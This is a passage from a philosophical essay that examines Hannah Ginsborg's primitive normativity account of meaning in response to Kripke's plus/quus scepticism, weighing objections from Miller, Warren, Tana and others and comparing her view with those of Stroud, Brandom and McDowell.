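Jared Warren's 2020 dispositional theory relies on stability of this kind. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, a person means addition by "+" if she is stably disposed to reply with the sum in the overwhelming majority of normal situations. A situation is normal if nothing, such as drink, exhaustion or mind-altering chemicals in the air, is interfering with her general cognitive functioning. Her disposition is stable if the ratio of other answers to sums tends towards zero as she meets more questions. Warren requires only that it is rational to be nearly certain that a clear-headed person will give the sum, so she could still slip.

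Ginsborg could adopt this and say that a speaker means addition if, in normal situations, the speaker stably gives the sum and takes it to be appropriate. "115" would then be a mistake when exhaustion explains it, even if it felt right. Exhaustion can be described without mentioning addition, so this would replace Ginsborg's circular ideal conditions with something more informative, at least for slips with this sort of cause.

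The encyclopedia replies, also citing a 2024 book by Miller, that Warren's conditions don't exclude the possibilities that worry the sceptic. Suppose that Jones is clear-headed and reliably gives the sum. He may mean addition and be answering correctly, or he may mean some quus-like function and be answering incorrectly. There are infinitely many such functions, and it is hard to see how a list of conditions like sobriety could exclude them all unless it included the condition that Jones means addition.

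A dispositionalist can fairly complain that this reply assumes what he denies. In his view, meaning addition just is having the stable disposition, so Jones can't have the disposition and mean something else. Similarly, someone who identifies water with H2O doesn't have to rule out that a glass of H2O contains some other liquid. But the identification has to give believable results in particular cases, and the person who never carries is a difficult one. If she is sober, rested and entirely consistent, Warren's test implies that she means addition without carrying and that "28" is the correct answer to her question "19 + 19". Adding the sense of appropriateness doesn't change this result, because "28" seems right to her.

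Ginsborg might accept this result, since she requires a speaker to be *reliably* disposed to give the sum. Perhaps a pupil who never carries, and sees nothing wrong, doesn't yet mean addition. Most of us would hesitate to say so, because if she counts out two heaps of 19 marbles and pushes them together, she will count 38, and she expects "+" to agree with counting. Henry Jackman argued in 2024 that Kripke's objections work only against theories that tie each word's meaning to a disposition to use that word, and that they fail if a person's dispositions as a whole fix the meanings of her words. On such a view, "28" could be a mistake because it conflicts with much else the pupil is disposed to say and do.

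This is the most natural explanation of why the pupil is adding badly, but it doesn't fit easily with Ginsborg's account, which explains what a speaker means by a word through her disposition to use it and her attitude to each use. The pupil takes "28" to fit her earlier answers and "38" to fit the marbles. Ginsborg would have to explain why the pupil's attitude to the marbles should decide what she means by "+".

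Neither proposal helps with remote quaddition. Every question a person can answer has the same answer under addition and remote quaddition, so a clear-headed person's answers approach perfect agreement with both at the same rate. Her counting and other uses of numbers also involve only numbers she can reach, so they don't distinguish the two functions either.

### Could the primitive "ought" decide?

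Ginsborg thinks not only that speakers have a sense of appropriateness but also that some responses really are appropriate to what came before. Olivia Sultanescu, who raised worries about Ginsborg's account in a 2021 paper, and Miller deny that these facts would fix the meaning where dispositions fail, in their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, revised in November 2026. The sceptic showed that a pattern of behaviour, described without mentioning meaning, fits indefinitely many interpretations. Sultanescu and Miller argue that a pattern of primitive "oughts" seems to have the same defect, since it specifies only which noises or movements ought to follow which circumstances.

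Suppose that the builder's assistant ought, in the primitive sense, to bring a slab whenever he hears "Slab". "Slab" could then be an order to bring a slab, or a report that the wall needs one, to which a helpful assistant responds by fetching it. Adding an "ought" to each of his movements therefore doesn't tell us which of the two he understands.

Ginsborg can reply that, on her view, dispositions fix meanings, not the "oughts" by themselves. The assistant presumably has other dispositions that would distinguish an order from a report. The encyclopedia answers that dispositions face the problems of finitude and error, so she still has to explain how anything in her theory fixes the correct use of a word in every case. This is a fair summary of her difficulty in the case of "plus".

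The objection is weaker against "oughts" that extend beyond anything a speaker can do. If the sum really is the appropriate answer to a trillion-digit "plus" question, given the ordinary answers that came before it, then the pattern of "oughts" distinguishes addition from remote quaddition. Ginsborg could use such facts to choose between meanings that fit a speaker's dispositions equally well. The speaker's dispositions would determine what she means wherever she has them, so the unknowing quadder would still mean quaddition. For questions she has no disposition to answer, the correct answer would be the one that really fits her past uses.

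Ginsborg doesn't propose this, but others have used similar tie-breakers. Lewis thought that addition is a more natural thing to mean than quaddition, and James Shaw argued in 2023 that we mean addition because it continues our clearly good answers in the most regular and uniform way. Boghossian objected to Lewis that he saw no obvious notion of naturalness that covers both mathematical functions and the properties in scientific laws. Shaw's proposal is closer to Ginsborg's appeal to intuition about "42" because it relies on our ordinary notions of regularity and uniformity.

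If Ginsborg took this way out, she would have to give up the idea that a word's meaning depends entirely on what its speakers do and take to be appropriate. For very large numbers, the word's meaning would depend on which answer fits, even though no speaker could ever take that answer to fit. There would also have to be a fact about which answer fits a finite list of past answers before anyone has meant anything by them.

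## What makes a response really fit past uses?

Even if everyone feels that "42" belongs after 40, it may not really belong there. Psychologists could confirm that people share the feeling by asking enough of them. In *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules*, Ginsborg goes beyond what she calls the "anthropological claim" that people have this feeling. She holds that the counting child, and the rest of us, are entitled to take "42" to be appropriate. She needs this stronger claim because her answer to the second challenge is that you ought to give "125" in light of your past answers, not just that you will feel you ought to.

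Ginsborg starts her defence with a child who has counted by twos up to 40 and asks us what she ought to say next. We would tell her "42" without first finding out whether anyone had specified that she was adding two each time. Outside philosophy, nobody would ask what entitles us to this answer. Ginsborg concludes that we share an intuition, prior to any theory, that "42" fits and that we may legitimately say so.

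Ginsborg accepts that only our intuition supports the child's claim. We can't back up that intuition with a rule, because on her view it is a judgement of primitive appropriateness, like the child's. But she thinks that if no such judgement were legitimate, we couldn't make sense of justifying anything by a rule either, since people can grasp rules only because they can first take particular steps to be appropriate. This argument will persuade only readers who already accept her account of rules.

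### The child who says "43"

A second child might have had the same lessons but say "43" after "40", and feel just as strongly that it fits. Neither child can cite a rule. It seems arbitrary to uphold the first child's claim and dismiss the second's.

Ginsborg replies that the two cases only look symmetrical. We may think, for theoretical reasons, that both claims are equally legitimate, but she holds that this thought is outweighed by our intuition that "42" fits and "43" doesn't. She thinks this is so even if we know that some people could have the opposite intuition and that no neutral principle would settle the matter.

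She compares this to a view the philosopher Bernard Williams defended about ethics. People who believe that every human being deserves equal consideration know that there are rival outlooks, and they can't refute all of them from premises everyone would accept. Williams thought this gives them no reason to abandon their belief.

The comparison supports the idea that a person can reasonably keep a conviction she can't defend to everyone. But the second child could defend "43" in the same way, so the comparison doesn't show that the first child is right. The two cases also differ, because someone who believes in equal consideration can connect that belief with other things she cares about and test it against hard cases, whereas the first child has nothing to add to her claim that "42" comes next.

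Ginsborg's account of the attitude makes the problem harder, because she takes a child's sense of what fits to follow from what the child's nature leads her to say. If "42" fits regardless of what human beings are like, we are lucky that our natural tendencies match the facts, and Ginsborg doesn't explain the match. If "42" fits because creatures like us go on that way, the match isn't luck, but then "43" would seem to fit for creatures like the second child, and the two answers would be symmetrical, which Ginsborg denies.

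Ginsborg could answer that all our basic judgements are in this position. We trust the simplest logical inferences because our brains find them compelling, and we can't defend them without using them. This is a fair reply, but a bad rule of inference would sooner or later lead us from truths to obvious falsehoods. A child who recites "43" after "40", by contrast, will face at worst other people's disapproval, unless she uses the numbers for something, such as counting shoes in pairs.

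### The child who says "30, 32"

Mathematicians may find the appeal to intuition naive for a different reason. Ginsborg notes that an online encyclopedia of number sequences lists 637 in which 2, 4, 6, 8 occurs. She imagines a tester who asks a child to continue 2, 4, 6, 8. The child says "30, 32, 126, 128, 8190, 8192" and insists, without explanation, that this is the right way to go on. The tester thinks she is saying numbers at random, but later discovers that they are the neighbours of the Mersenne primes, the primes that are one less than a power of two. The first few are 3, 7, 31, 127 and 8191, so 2 and 4 are the neighbours of 3, 6 and 8 are the neighbours of 7, and 30 comes next.

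Ginsborg maintains that this gifted child has not gone on as she ought, in the primitive sense, even though it would seem absurd to tell her so. "30" is correct relative to a rule about Mersenne primes, but the child isn't entitled to claim that it fits 2, 4, 6, 8 when nobody has specified a rule. She owes the tester an explanation, whereas a child who says "10" doesn't. Ginsborg adds that if the gifted child has no inclination to say "10" at all, we can conclude that her mathematical abilities are defective in some way.

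The idea of owing an explanation is useful because it appeals to something we can observe in ordinary life. Even a specialist in Mersenne primes would be puzzled by "30" until she saw the connection, but "10" would not puzzle her. The remark about a defect is less helpful to Ginsborg, because it suggests that we are judging the child by what is normal for human beings, which again makes the fit look dependent on human nature.

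Other sequences are less clear. After 1, 2, 4, some people will say "8" because they see doubling, and others "7" because the gaps are growing by one. Neither answer seems to be the one that comes next. Ginsborg can allow that many sequences have no uniquely appropriate continuation, but she needs your past answers to "plus" questions to have one, as 2, 4, 6, 8 seems to.

### Knowing how to go on

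In her 2011 paper, Ginsborg treats the question of what you meant as the more important of the sceptic's challenges. She later came to think that the sceptic's argument rests on a claim about what you can know. She first developed this epistemological reading in *Leaps in the Dark* (2018). Miller reconstructs it in detail in *Kripke's Wittgenstein's Skepticism about Rules and Meaning*.

Her model is René Descartes's *Meditations*. Descartes believes that he is sitting by the fire, but he can't rule out that he is dreaming, and so he seems not to know that he is by the fire. In Ginsborg's version of Kripke's argument, the possibility that you meant quaddition plays the part of the dream:

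1. If you don't know that you meant addition by "+", you don't know that you ought to say "125" to accord with your previous uses of "+".
2. No evidence you could obtain would justify the claim that you meant addition and not quaddition, so you don't know that you meant addition.
3. Therefore, you don't know that you ought to say "125".
4. To mean something by an expression, you need to know how you ought to use it to accord with your previous uses.
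5. Therefore, you don't mean anything by "+".

Ginsborg rejects the first step. You could concede that you used to mean quaddition, so that "125" conflicts with what you meant, and still know that "125" accords with your previous uses.

In *Wittgenstein on Going On*, Ginsborg argues that Wittgenstein would reject it too. A pupil who has written the even numbers up to 1000 can say that "1002" is called for, regardless of whether he was following the add-two rule or a rule on which the steps get bigger after 1000. He doesn't need to justify his confidence. In *Zettel*, Wittgenstein describes people who learn to continue series from examples alone, and says the idea of justifying every step by something in the mind would be alien to them.

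*Going on as one ought* develops the point that the sceptic's "ought" connects a present use with past ones. Ginsborg opposes Gary Ebbs's claim, in a 1997 book, that Kripke talks about the past only because the sceptic can't coherently question what his listener's words mean now. If that were the only reason, she argues, the sceptic could have put his question entirely in the past tense and asked whether you were right to say "125" yesterday, given what you meant yesterday. Ebbs does put the question this way, but Kripke asks what you should say now, while doubting what you meant before. Ebbs (2021) responded to her interpretation of Wittgenstein in *Ginsborg's Reading of Wittgenstein on Rules and Normativity*.

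Ginsborg returned to the epistemological reading in *Putting Wittgenstein Back into Kripkenstein* (2024). The threat to meaning, as she now describes it, is that on each occasion you can't know that your use of a word conforms to previous uses, so you go on "blindly", without the understanding that meaningful use requires. According to Tana's (2024) critical notice of Claudine Verheggen's edited volume *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, which contains the chapter, Ginsborg starts from Wittgenstein's teacher, who sees a pupil write 1004 after 1000. If the teacher doesn't know that it is the pupil who has gone wrong, the teacher is also taking a leap in the dark and understands the series no better than the pupil does. Ginsborg answers that the teacher can know how to go on without appealing to what "+2" means.

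Ginsborg prefers this reading partly because it makes the sceptic harder to dismiss. On the more common metaphysical reading, the sceptic asks how you know what you meant only as a vivid way of asking whether there is any fact to know. A non-reductionist can then reply that there is such a fact and it is basic. Miller, who defends the metaphysical reading, denies that this reply is easy. People usually know what they mean without inferring it, yet what they go on to do can show that they were wrong, and a non-reductionist has to explain how one state can have both features.

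Miller also cites Kripke's remark that not even an omniscient God could establish whether you meant plus or quus. Kripke infers from this that there was no fact about what you meant. If the problem were the limits of your evidence, it would be hard to see why Kripke mentions God. This is strong evidence about what Kripke had in mind, though Ginsborg could still be right that the epistemological argument poses the better problem.

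Her reading also invites the easy reply "I just know that I meant addition". Ginsborg says that anyone who replies this way refuses to take the sceptic seriously, like someone who tells Descartes "I just know I'm awake". Miller thinks such replies are sometimes legitimate, and he borrows an example from Crispin Wright. Suppose you claim to have seen rain yesterday, and a sceptic forbids you to rely on your memory of seeing it. You can cite damp ground and weather records, but he can accept all of them and still deny that you saw rain. Yet nobody would conclude from this that you don't know what you saw.

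Tana argues that this dispute raises a problem for both Ginsborg and Miller. Ginsborg seems to be saying that you just know that "125" fits, but if "I just know" is no answer to a sceptic about knowledge, she can't use it either. Miller can't approve of such answers in general and then object when Ginsborg gives one.

Ginsborg has a reasonable defence, because the sceptic's only ground for doubting that "125" fits your past uses is that you might have meant quaddition. If that possibility is irrelevant to what fits, you have no reason to give up your confidence. Some philosophers answer Descartes similarly, by denying that you must know you aren't dreaming before you can know you are by the fire. But as Tana observes, those philosophers usually also explain how ordinary experience entitles us to our beliefs. Ginsborg only presumes the entitlement. He adds that she models it on Kant's judgement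 of beauty, which Kant did not consider a kind of knowledge. That matters more in her later papers, where she claims that we *know* which response fits, than in 2011, when she claimed only that we are entitled to our view.

### Past uses that nobody remembers

Ginsborg's definition of meaning relies on the speaker's attitude, not on whether the answers really are appropriate, so someone can mean quaddition without knowing it. Her reply to the second challenge relies on the fact that "125" does fit your past answers and, in the later papers, also on your knowing that it does. Miller raises three problems for the reply, some of which also affect the definition.

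One objection is that speakers don't remember their past uses. Miller asks the reader to describe how she has used "+" in the past 24 hours without mentioning what she meant by it, which hardly anyone could do. He thinks it is far-fetched to say that speakers even have *beliefs* about these uses, so it makes little sense to say that they know what accords with them. Ginsborg adds to the problem by including uses that the speaker has observed in her parents and teachers. If he may mention meaning, however, Miller says he certainly has a belief about his past use, namely that he meant addition.

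The problem also affects the definition, which says that the speaker takes her answer to be appropriate *in light of* her past uses. The problem does not arise for the counting child, who has just recited the numbers leading up to "42", or for anyone continuing a pattern that is in front of them. But Ginsborg wants to treat words in the same way. In *Wittgenstein on Going On*, she describes a child learning "red" as continuing a sequence of utterances spread over a long time and full of interruptions, which nobody could recite.

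Ginsborg could reply that a person can have an attitude to her past uses without being able to list them. You may think a soup tastes the way your grandmother's did, even if you can't describe any occasion when you ate hers. Similarly, a speaker can take "125" to fit the way she has been answering "plus" questions. This seems to be enough for her to have the attitude the definition requires.

The sense that an answer fits your past uses is not obviously enough for knowledge that it does. With the soup, you have some memory of the taste to compare with what is in your mouth. With "plus", you may have nothing that represents your past answers except your present inclination to say "125". Someone who unknowingly means quaddition is just as strongly inclined to say "5", and he is wrong about what fits. Ginsborg might try to avoid this by dropping the reference to the past, so that the speaker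 takes "125" to fit only the question she has just heard. But then Ginsborg can no longer say that the quadder is wrong about his past answers, because he would have no view about them.

### Different pasts, same answer

Miller's next problem concerns two ordinary English speakers, Smith and Jones, who both ought to answer "125". Ginsborg holds that what each ought to say depends on what fits their own past use of "+". But Smith and Jones have added different numbers on different occasions and heard different people do it, so their past uses differ. Miller asks how these claims can all be true.

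The same response can fit different histories of use without contradiction, just as different pieces of evidence can support the same conclusion. Suppose one child counts by twos from 2 and another from 20. By the time they reach 40, they have recited different sequences, but "42" comes next for both.

Miller can fairly ask why the same answer should fit so many different histories. Tana says that on Ginsborg's view the histories converge "magically". Ginsborg can explain why Smith and Jones both *feel* that "125" fits, since they share human nature and had similar training. That explains their shared attitude, so her definition of meaning is safe. But shared human nature doesn't explain why "125" really fits both histories, unless what fits depends on human nature after all.

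Some histories of use also seem too thin to make any particular answer fit. A child might have met "plus" only in "2 plus 2 is 4". Two times two is also 4, so if she is asked for 68 plus 57, her history supports 125 no more than 3,876, which is 68 times 57. Ginsborg could say that nothing fits yet and that the child needs more examples. This is plausible, but nobody can say how many examples are enough, and a speaker's only way to check that she has had enough is her own confidence.

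### The stray 15

Miller's last problem is that people's past uses contain mistakes. Ginsborg's example of the child who has recited 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 40 is tidier than real life, because every number the child said happens to obey the rule that we will eventually credit her with. Miller thinks that a real child is just as likely to have said:

2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14, 15, 16, ..., 40

Miller thinks it unlikely that "42" fits this series too, since we want "42" to be what fits the tidy series. But if we ignore 15 because it is a mistake, we seem to be relying on the rule "add two", since that is the rule it breaks. Then "42" fits what the child meant, or was supposed to mean, and not simply what she said.

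Miller gives too little weight to the possibility that "42" fits both series. If different histories can call for the same response, a series with one stray number can have the same continuation as a series with none. This also seems intuitively right. If we showed people the series with the stray number and asked what comes next, most would say "42" and point out that the 15 looks odd.

Someone who hears a child say 15 after 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14 can find it odd without appealing to a rule that the child was following. Ginsborg distinguishes a response that is "not appropriate" from one that is a mistake. The number that fits here is 16, and 15 fails to fit in the same sense that "43" fails to fit after 40. Ginsborg can say this even if the child had no rule in mind and was saying numbers at random. Calling the 15 a misfit, unlike calling it a mistake, doesn't presuppose meaning.

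We still need to know why a misfit shouldn't affect what comes later, since "42" is supposed to fit the child's previous behaviour, and that behaviour includes saying "15". Wittgenstein imagines training someone to draw a line in which a dash is repeatedly followed by two dots. Suppose that in one place the pupil has drawn only one dot. We can see where the line goes wrong and how it should continue, although the marks mean nothing. So it seems that people can recognise how to continue an imperfect pattern without first deciding what anyone meant by it. With many more irregularities, we would no longer be able to tell what comes next, but Ginsborg can accept that in such a case no continuation fits.

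This reply works for occasional slips but not for regular ones. Kripke's pupil who never carries answers "28" to 19 + 19. Her past answers form a perfectly regular pattern, and answering "115" to 68 + 57 continues it. If Ginsborg's "ought" depends on what fits the pupil's own past answers, then the pupil ought to say "115", and the reply meant to vindicate "125" supports the wrong sum.

The definition of meaning doesn't use this "ought", so it leaves open whether the pupil means addition. The problem is with Ginsborg's reply to the sceptic. She could naturally respond that past uses include the teacher's. The pupil has seen her teacher add 19 and 19 and get 38, and "125" fits the teacher's answers. But then the pupil's history contains two regular patterns that disagree, and Ginsborg needs a reason to favour the teacher's. She can't say that the teacher's answers are correct, because whether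 an answer is correct depends on what "plus" means. She could favour the more common pattern, since the pupil has perhaps heard more people carry than not. But then what the pupil ought to say would depend on how many people she happens to have overheard, and enough homework done alone could make her own pattern the one she ought to follow.

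## Is the view really distinct from its rivals?

Ginsborg calls her account a middle way between full non-reductionism and plain dispositionalism, so it has to differ from both and improve on both. Miller argues in *Rule-Following, Meaning, and Primitive Normativity* that it risks becoming one or the other, and that there is no reason to prefer it to the non-reductionism of Stroud and McDowell.

The threat of collapse comes from the speaker's sense of appropriateness. We can set out the argument like this:

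1. Taking a response to be appropriate either is a thought with content or it isn't.
2. If it is, Ginsborg has to accept its content as basic, because Kripke's objections would return if she explained it by dispositions. Accepting basic facts about content is what non-reductionists do.
3. If it isn't, it is a feeling that accompanies a disposition, and dispositionalists have no quarrel with feelings.
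4. So the account is a version of non-reductionism or a version of dispositionalism.

Ginsborg has not always described the awareness of appropriateness in the same way. In *Inside and Outside Language*, she says that we needn't think of it as itself meaningful, since it doesn't guide anyone. Two pages later she grants that it arguably has content. In *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules* she simply calls it an intentional attitude, meaning one that is about something.

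Even if the attitude has content, that doesn't make Ginsborg a non-reductionist about meaning. Non-reductionists hold that nobody can explain in more basic terms what it is to mean addition, and Ginsborg offers such an explanation. Her explanation can succeed even if she can't explain the attitude itself, just as someone can explain the tides by gravity without explaining gravity. But this defence works only if the sceptic's question about "plus" doesn't arise in the same form for "appropriate".

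### "Appropriate" or "quappropriate"?

Haddock's challenge about "quorrect" applies equally to "quappropriate". Even if the counting child never gave herself a rule containing the word "appropriate", the sceptic can ask what makes hers a thought about what is appropriate rather than *quappropriate*.

Ginsborg replies that "appropriate" is a special case, because our grasp of the concept doesn't seem to depend on an ability to "go on" from uses of the word in particular cases. A child learns "green" by seeing some green things and going on from there, so the sceptic can point out that those things also fit a deviant concept. But nobody teaches a child what it is for something to be appropriate by showing her examples. The child must already have the attitude of taking things to be appropriate to learn from examples of anything.

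I think this reply confuses how a person comes to have a concept with what having it consists in. If human beings were born able to add, the sceptic couldn't appeal to examples they had learned from, but he could still ask why their inborn ability is an ability to add rather than to compute a function that differs from addition only for numbers too long for anyone to read. The reply does better on the epistemological reading that Ginsborg came to favour, on which the sceptic asks how you know that a new use accords with your past ones. If nobody grasps "appropriate" by going on from past uses, that question doesn't arise for that concept.

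Ginsborg could also point out that the sceptic himself needs the concept of "should". He asks why you *should* say "125", and his question has no definite content if no thought about what you should say has any. But Kripke's sceptic can use concepts for the sake of argument. He lets you assume that your present words have meaning, then withdraws that assumption once he has persuaded you that your past words had none.

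A less exotic alternative than "quappropriate" causes more trouble. When the child insists that 42 "comes next", she might be thinking only that 42 is what *usually* comes next. A commuter who has always seen the express follow the local train will be surprised when it doesn't, even if he regarded his expectation as only a prediction. The child could likewise be surprised at "43" whether she thinks 42 is appropriate or only usual.

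Saying that the child regards "43" as a mistake would help, since the commuter has no such attitude to an empty track. But Ginsborg can't put this into the basic attitude, because she explains mistakes in terms of meaning and meaning in terms of the attitude. So she has to describe a thought that is more than an expectation and less than a judgement about correct and incorrect answers. This thought starts to presuppose the understanding she wants to explain as it gets closer to a judgement, and becomes hard to tell from something a parrot might have as it gets closer to an expectation.

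### Stroud's natural reactions

Ginsborg has raised a similar dilemma about the natural reactions on which, according to Stroud, communication depends. Stroud's examples of people who lack these reactions include the pupil who writes 1004 after 1000 and sellers who price wood by the area of ground it covers. He says that our agreement in these reactions is agreement in behaving in certain ways, not in accepting certain truths. Yet he also describes it as agreement in "finding" or "supposing" that writing 1002 is doing the same as before.

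Ginsborg thinks Stroud can't easily hold both that our reaction is a natural starting point and that we judge it to be the same as what we did before. If we write 1002 after 1000 because we judge that it is the same, the judgement is our reason for writing it, and the reaction is not the natural starting point Stroud wanted. If we judge that it is the same because we have a brute urge to write 1002, it is unclear why an urge should produce such a sophisticated judgement.

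Ginsborg's solution is that the reaction consists in writing 1002 with the awareness that this is appropriate. This reaction is a judgement, but a more primitive kind than accepting a proposition. A person counts as accepting the proposition that 1002 continues the series in the same way only because she is inclined to write 1002 with this awareness.

Ginsborg can answer the collapse argument by saying that it leaves out a possibility between a full-blown thought and a mere feeling. This fits some familiar experiences. When you straighten a picture, you may nudge the frame until it looks right without accepting any proposition about angles. But Ginsborg also says that the primitive judgement differs from a brute reaction *only* in the awareness of appropriateness, and asking what that awareness is an awareness of raises the question of content again. She has described the kind of state she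 needs, and shown that Stroud needs it too, but she has not shown how there can be such a state.

### Awareness of one's own response

David Lauer reaches a harsher verdict in *Concepts, Normativity, and Self-Knowledge*. He takes from Kripke a standard that any account of concepts in terms of normativity must meet, and argues that two of Ginsborg's core claims each prevent her account from meeting it. He concludes that primitive normativity does not avoid the choice Kripke left us with.

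Self-knowledge is a good place to look for the difficulty, because Ginsborg's speaker has to be aware of her own responses. The builder's assistant thinks of what he is doing simply as *this*. But in bringing a slab he is also lifting something heavy, walking towards the wall and getting dust on his shirt. Something has to determine that his thought is about bringing a slab and not one of these other things.

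If "this" picks out bringing a slab because the assistant knows that he is bringing a slab, then he already has the concept of a slab, which Ginsborg denies he needs. She would more naturally say that a single thought doesn't settle what "this" picks out, and that it depends on his disposition to have similar thoughts when he brings other slabs and not when he brings pillars. This is consistent with her account, but it means that his dispositions determine even what his thought is about.

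We can also ask how much the assistant must know about himself. If he must think of himself as someone who has thoughts and can get things right, it is hard to believe that small children have the attitude, let alone the clapping baby whom Ginsborg credits with some recognition that her clap is the thing to do. If he needs only the awareness of his own movements that many animals have, the parrot seems to have it too, and we still need to know what the parrot lacks. Ginsborg answers that the parrot doesn't take its response to fit, but that is the attitude we wanted to understand, so the appeal to self-awareness hasn't made it any clearer.

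According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wright also thinks a theory of meaning should explain how speakers know what they mean without watching how they use their words. In Ginsborg's account, you may be aware that "125" strikes you as fitting, but what you mean also depends on how you would respond to other questions, which that awareness doesn't cover. That is why she can describe someone who means quaddition without realising it.

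### Which side pulls harder?

The dispositionalist side of the dilemma is more serious. If Ginsborg concedes that the thought of appropriateness is basic, she loses very little, since she has said from the beginning that her reduction is partial. She would need to give the sceptic a better reason for treating "appropriate" differently, but her explanation of "plus" and "green" would be unaffected.

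Ginsborg's view remains difficult to distinguish from dispositionalism however much content we give to the attitude. The adder and the quadder have the same attitude to their answers, so she has to explain why someone means one function and not the other in the same way the dispositionalist does, and her explanation succeeds or fails for the same reasons.

The ways out of this problem lead towards non-reductionism. Ginsborg might say that a speaker's dispositions to add count, and her dispositions to forget the 1 don't, because the speaker *understands* the sign as a sign for addition. But then Ginsborg is relying on the fact she set out to explain. Or she might appeal to facts about which answer really fits the speaker's past uses. But then she needs one such basic fact for each question that nobody could answer, and she could no longer say that she asks us to accept only one basic attitude.

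The collapse is therefore only partial. Ginsborg needs no such help for words like "green", and her account of them can remain distinct from dispositionalism while positing only a few basic facts, but for "plus" she has to choose between these two advantages.

### Brandom's social norms

Brandom also looks for a position between meaning and mere behaviour. He explains meaning by the use of words, which he describes in terms of norms but without mentioning meanings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that what a speaker means by an utterance depends on what it commits her to and what would entitle her to it. If I say that a wire is copper, for example, I commit myself to its conducting electricity, and a chemist's report may entitle me to say it. On his view, such commitments exist because people treat one another as having them.

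Unlike Brandom's norms, Ginsborg's are natural and don't depend on reasons. Hers apply primarily to responses that people don't infer from anything, such as saying "green" when shown a lime, while his apply primarily to inferences.

Making the norms social has an obvious advantage in the case of the pupil who never carries. She is content with "28" as the answer to 19 + 19, and her own sense of appropriateness gives us no way to count it as a mistake. On an account like Brandom's, other people can hold her to 38 because they treat her as having asked a question about addition. Inferences also help to distinguish meanings. A builder who says "Slab" to report that the wall needs one has to withdraw the report if he finds the wall finished, but he can order a slab for no reason at all.

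But Brandom has similar problems with content. Treating someone as committed to something is an attitude, and the sceptic can ask what makes it that attitude. Daniel Whiting objects that, on Brandom's picture, utterances are ultimately only "normatively constrained noise- or mark-makings". If we may not mention what the noises mean, a complete list of which noises commit people to which others may still fit several interpretations. The encyclopedia raises the same difficulty for Ginsborg. A community's commitments also don't cover every case, since no community has ever held anyone to the sum of two numbers that none of its members could read.

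The comparison with Brandom suggests that there is room for a view of this kind, because he is plainly neither a dispositionalist nor someone who takes meaning as basic. Ginsborg's version requires less of the people it describes, and it gives her fewer resources for saying which of two meanings they have in mind.

### Why not stop at meaning?

Miller's other charge is that there is no motive for accepting the account over the views of Stroud and McDowell. It is a charge she could face even if her account were perfectly stable:

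1. Stroud and McDowell accept facts about meaning as basic, and Ginsborg accepts the sense of appropriateness as basic.
2. It is worth replacing one basic fact with another only if the new one explains something that the old one left unexplained.
3. The sense of appropriateness explains nothing about meaning that Stroud and McDowell leave unexplained.
4. So we have no reason to prefer Ginsborg's account to theirs.

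Ginsborg has to deny the third premise. One reason to deny it is economy. She needs only one basic attitude, whereas non-reductionists seem to need a separate basic fact for each thing a person can mean. They may reply that they too accept only one *kind* of basic fact, just as a physicist who takes mass as basic can accept many different masses. But masses differ only in amount, which isn't how meaning slab differs from meaning addition. Ginsborg explains the variety of meanings by the variety of dispositions, which everyone has to recognise anyway. I find this a good reason to prefer her account, to the extent that the dispositions do vary with the meanings.

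Ginsborg's main reason for rejecting non-reductionism is that it doesn't explain why we can predict what a speaker will do from what she means. Miller's later work offers a non-reductionist explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that Jones means addition if he intends to use "+" in accordance with the standard for addition, and that it is a basic fact that his intention concerns addition and not quaddition. But Jones can have this intention partly because he is human, and general facts of nature all but guarantee that humans will succeed in the relevant training. So we can expect Jones to answer "125" to "68 + 57" because he intends to add and his training has made him good at it.

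This weakens Ginsborg's advantage considerably. She can object that an intention to add already bears both on what Jones will do and on what would count as doing it right, and that Miller has not explained how these two features, which she wanted to connect, come together. But Miller believes that nothing more basic could explain this, so they disagree about whether there is anything left to explain.

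McDowell's refusal to look for anything beneath facts about meaning is known as quietism. Ginsborg replied to it in *Skepticism and Quietism about Meaning and Normativity* (2022), which appeared in *Reason in Nature*, Matthew Boyle and Evgenia Mylonaki's collection of essays on McDowell. She agrees that explanation has to stop somewhere, but thinks that McDowell invokes quietism "too soon". In her view, Kripke's sceptic raises a real problem about meaning that we can solve by appealing to more primitive normative attitudes. It is these attitudes that we can't call into question.

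Ginsborg had already argued in *Inside and Outside Language* that we cannot say what entitles us to treat our natural reactions as appropriate. We would have to understand any principle we offered as a justification, and on her account that means taking our responses to the principle to be appropriate too.

This is a good argument against looking for a principle, but McDowell could use a similar one, since anything that justified our understanding of words would itself have to be understood. The regress shows only that justification must stop somewhere, so we need a different reason to stop at one level rather than the other. Ginsborg's reason, as Boyle and Mylonaki summarise it, is that McDowell doesn't address how a child can learn to act in accord with what she and others have done before, rather than with her understanding of a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives her some support by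 saying that even if we drop every assumption about interpretation and guidance, we can still ask what makes a standard of correct use possible.

### One ingredient or two?

McDowell has another reason to resist, which doesn't depend on quietism. He rejects accounts that divide human perception into a core we share with other animals and an extra ingredient that makes us rational. On his view, we have what animals have, perceptual sensitivity to our surroundings, but "in a special form". Boyle and Mylonaki call the approach he rejects *additive* and his own *transformative*.

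Ginsborg's account looks additive. She explains the child's saying "green" in the same way as the parrot's and then adds the sense of appropriateness. In *Inside and Outside Language* she imagines the assistant first without the attitude and then with it, and insists that his behaviour needs no new explanation. If we can remove the attitude and leave everything else unchanged, a dispositionalist will say that the part that matters is already present without it.

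But other passages suggest something closer to McDowell. In *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules*, the speaker's disposition is from the start a disposition to give an answer *and* take it to be appropriate. Ginsborg describes our response to a pointing hand in the same way. On this reading, the child has a different disposition that happens to produce similar sounds, rather than the parrot's disposition with something added. Boyle and Mylonaki report that Ginsborg thinks primitive normativity is compatible with the spirit of McDowell's view. However, the closer she comes to his view, the less she can say that the child's responses have the same naturalistic explanation as the parrot's, which is what made her account look more informative than his.

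Not all non-reductionists are quietists, so refuting McDowell wouldn't be enough to rule out non-reductionism. Verheggen, who builds on Donald Davidson's work, denies that meaning can be reduced to something else but thinks we can still discover what it requires. She argues that having a language requires being aware that one might be mistaken, and that this awareness has to come from talking with another person about a shared world. If she is right, the primitive attitude can't be the foundation of meaning, because Ginsborg deliberately leaves the idea of a mistake out of it.

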